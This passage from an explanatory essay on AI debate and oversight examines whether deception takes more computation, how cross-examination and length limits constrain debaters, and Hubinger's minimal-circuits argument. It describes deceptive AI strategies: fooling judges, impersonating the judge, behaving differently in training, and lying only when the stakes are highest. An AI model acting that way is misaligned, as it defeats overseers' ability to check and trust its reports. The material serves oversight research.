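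This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They think training with debate will produce critics that fool the judge unless something restrains them. A length limit also removed AI persuaders' advantage over coached human debaters.

Prover-estimator debate has not yet worked in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles in debates about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the larger models didn't improve steadily either. The provers often divided a claim into smaller ones that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which would favour honesty between ideal players don't necessarily teach real models to play honestly, but they don't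 think this refutes the theory. They think the models' small size is probably one cause of the failure, but doesn't fully explain it. None of these experiments was designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, so they don't show how common such arguments would be between stronger debaters.

### Whether lying takes more computation

People often assume that lying takes more work than telling the truth, because true statements are automatically consistent with each other and invented ones aren't. Complexity theory gives this some support. If each fact in a story is a true-or-false variable and each thing an overseer might check is a condition on those variables, then inventing a consistent false story is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard in general.

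Keeping lies consistent can be hard, but a liar can choose a lie that is easy to keep consistent. For example, a contractor who inflates one invoice only has to change the total and the tax to match. The supplier's copy of the invoice exposes the contractor, and more computing power can't change a document the contractor has no access to. Keeping lies consistent is therefore hard mainly when the overseer has independent records.

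Overseers can make lying harder. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the liar normally had to name a false digit before the game and stick to it. When Irving and colleagues let the liar win with any wrong digit, the honest side's success rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. A judge can also question copies of a debater separately, so that a lie told to suit one question may contradict the answer to another. In theory, this *cross-examination* extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. It works only if the copies can't communicate, and it is weaker if they can all work out the same false story independently.

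Training that favoured fast programs might favour honest AIs over deceptive ones, because a deceptive AI has to work out whether it is still in training and decide whether to misbehave, on top of doing its task.

Evan Hubinger examined a version of this idea in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* A *circuit* here is a fixed network of logic gates, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that does it well enough with the fewest gates. Hubinger argues that if the minimal circuit for some varied set of tasks works by searching for actions that serve a goal, and behaves deceptively on at least one of those tasks, then one can construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The pressure to be small applies to the circuit as a whole, and doesn't ensure that whatever the circuit learns or searches for while running is honest.

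One reply was that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property a circuit might have, so it reveals little about deception in particular. Other critics doubt that search is the most efficient way to do the tasks modern networks are used for. They also point out that ordinary training doesn't reward small circuits, because developers fix a network's size and running time in advance. That objection equally weakens Hubinger's argument and the hope that training already favours honest programs. Hubinger's result shows that a preference for small circuits doesn't guarantee honesty, but leaves open whether it would help on average.

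Even if deception always took extra computation, the difference could be too small to matter. If a task takes a billion steps and checking for signs of a test takes a million, a penalty on computation would have to be sensitive to a difference of 0.1%.

Deception can also take less computation than honesty, because claiming to have done a difficult job is easier than doing it. For Kenton and colleagues' model, impersonating the judge was easier than solving more problems. But when they instructed models to give wrong answers, training made the models ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to convince a judge who could often spot mistakes. Whether honesty takes less computation than deception therefore depends largely on how good the checking is.

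### Claims with nothing to check

Interactive proofs need a precise statement to prove, and debates need to end in something the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss. Debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

An overseer often has to act on a forecast before anyone can check it. If an AI gives a new medicine a 90% chance of passing its trials, a debate can expose mistakes in the AI's reasoning but can't settle whether the medicine will pass. Even if the medicine fails, that doesn't show the forecast was dishonest. An overseer can learn more from 100 such forecasts, because an honest and accurate forecaster would almost never have 40 of them fail. But an AI could forecast honestly 99 times and lie once, when the stakes were highest. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance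 and successfully argues that it is justified, which would at least discourage false confidence.

Claims about intentions are even harder to check, because later events may never reveal whether they were true. Neither a proof nor a second debater can reveal a hidden aim that makes no difference to the AI's answers. An overseer can sometimes replace such a claim with one that can be stated precisely, such as the claim that none of the AI's permitted actions opens an internet connection.
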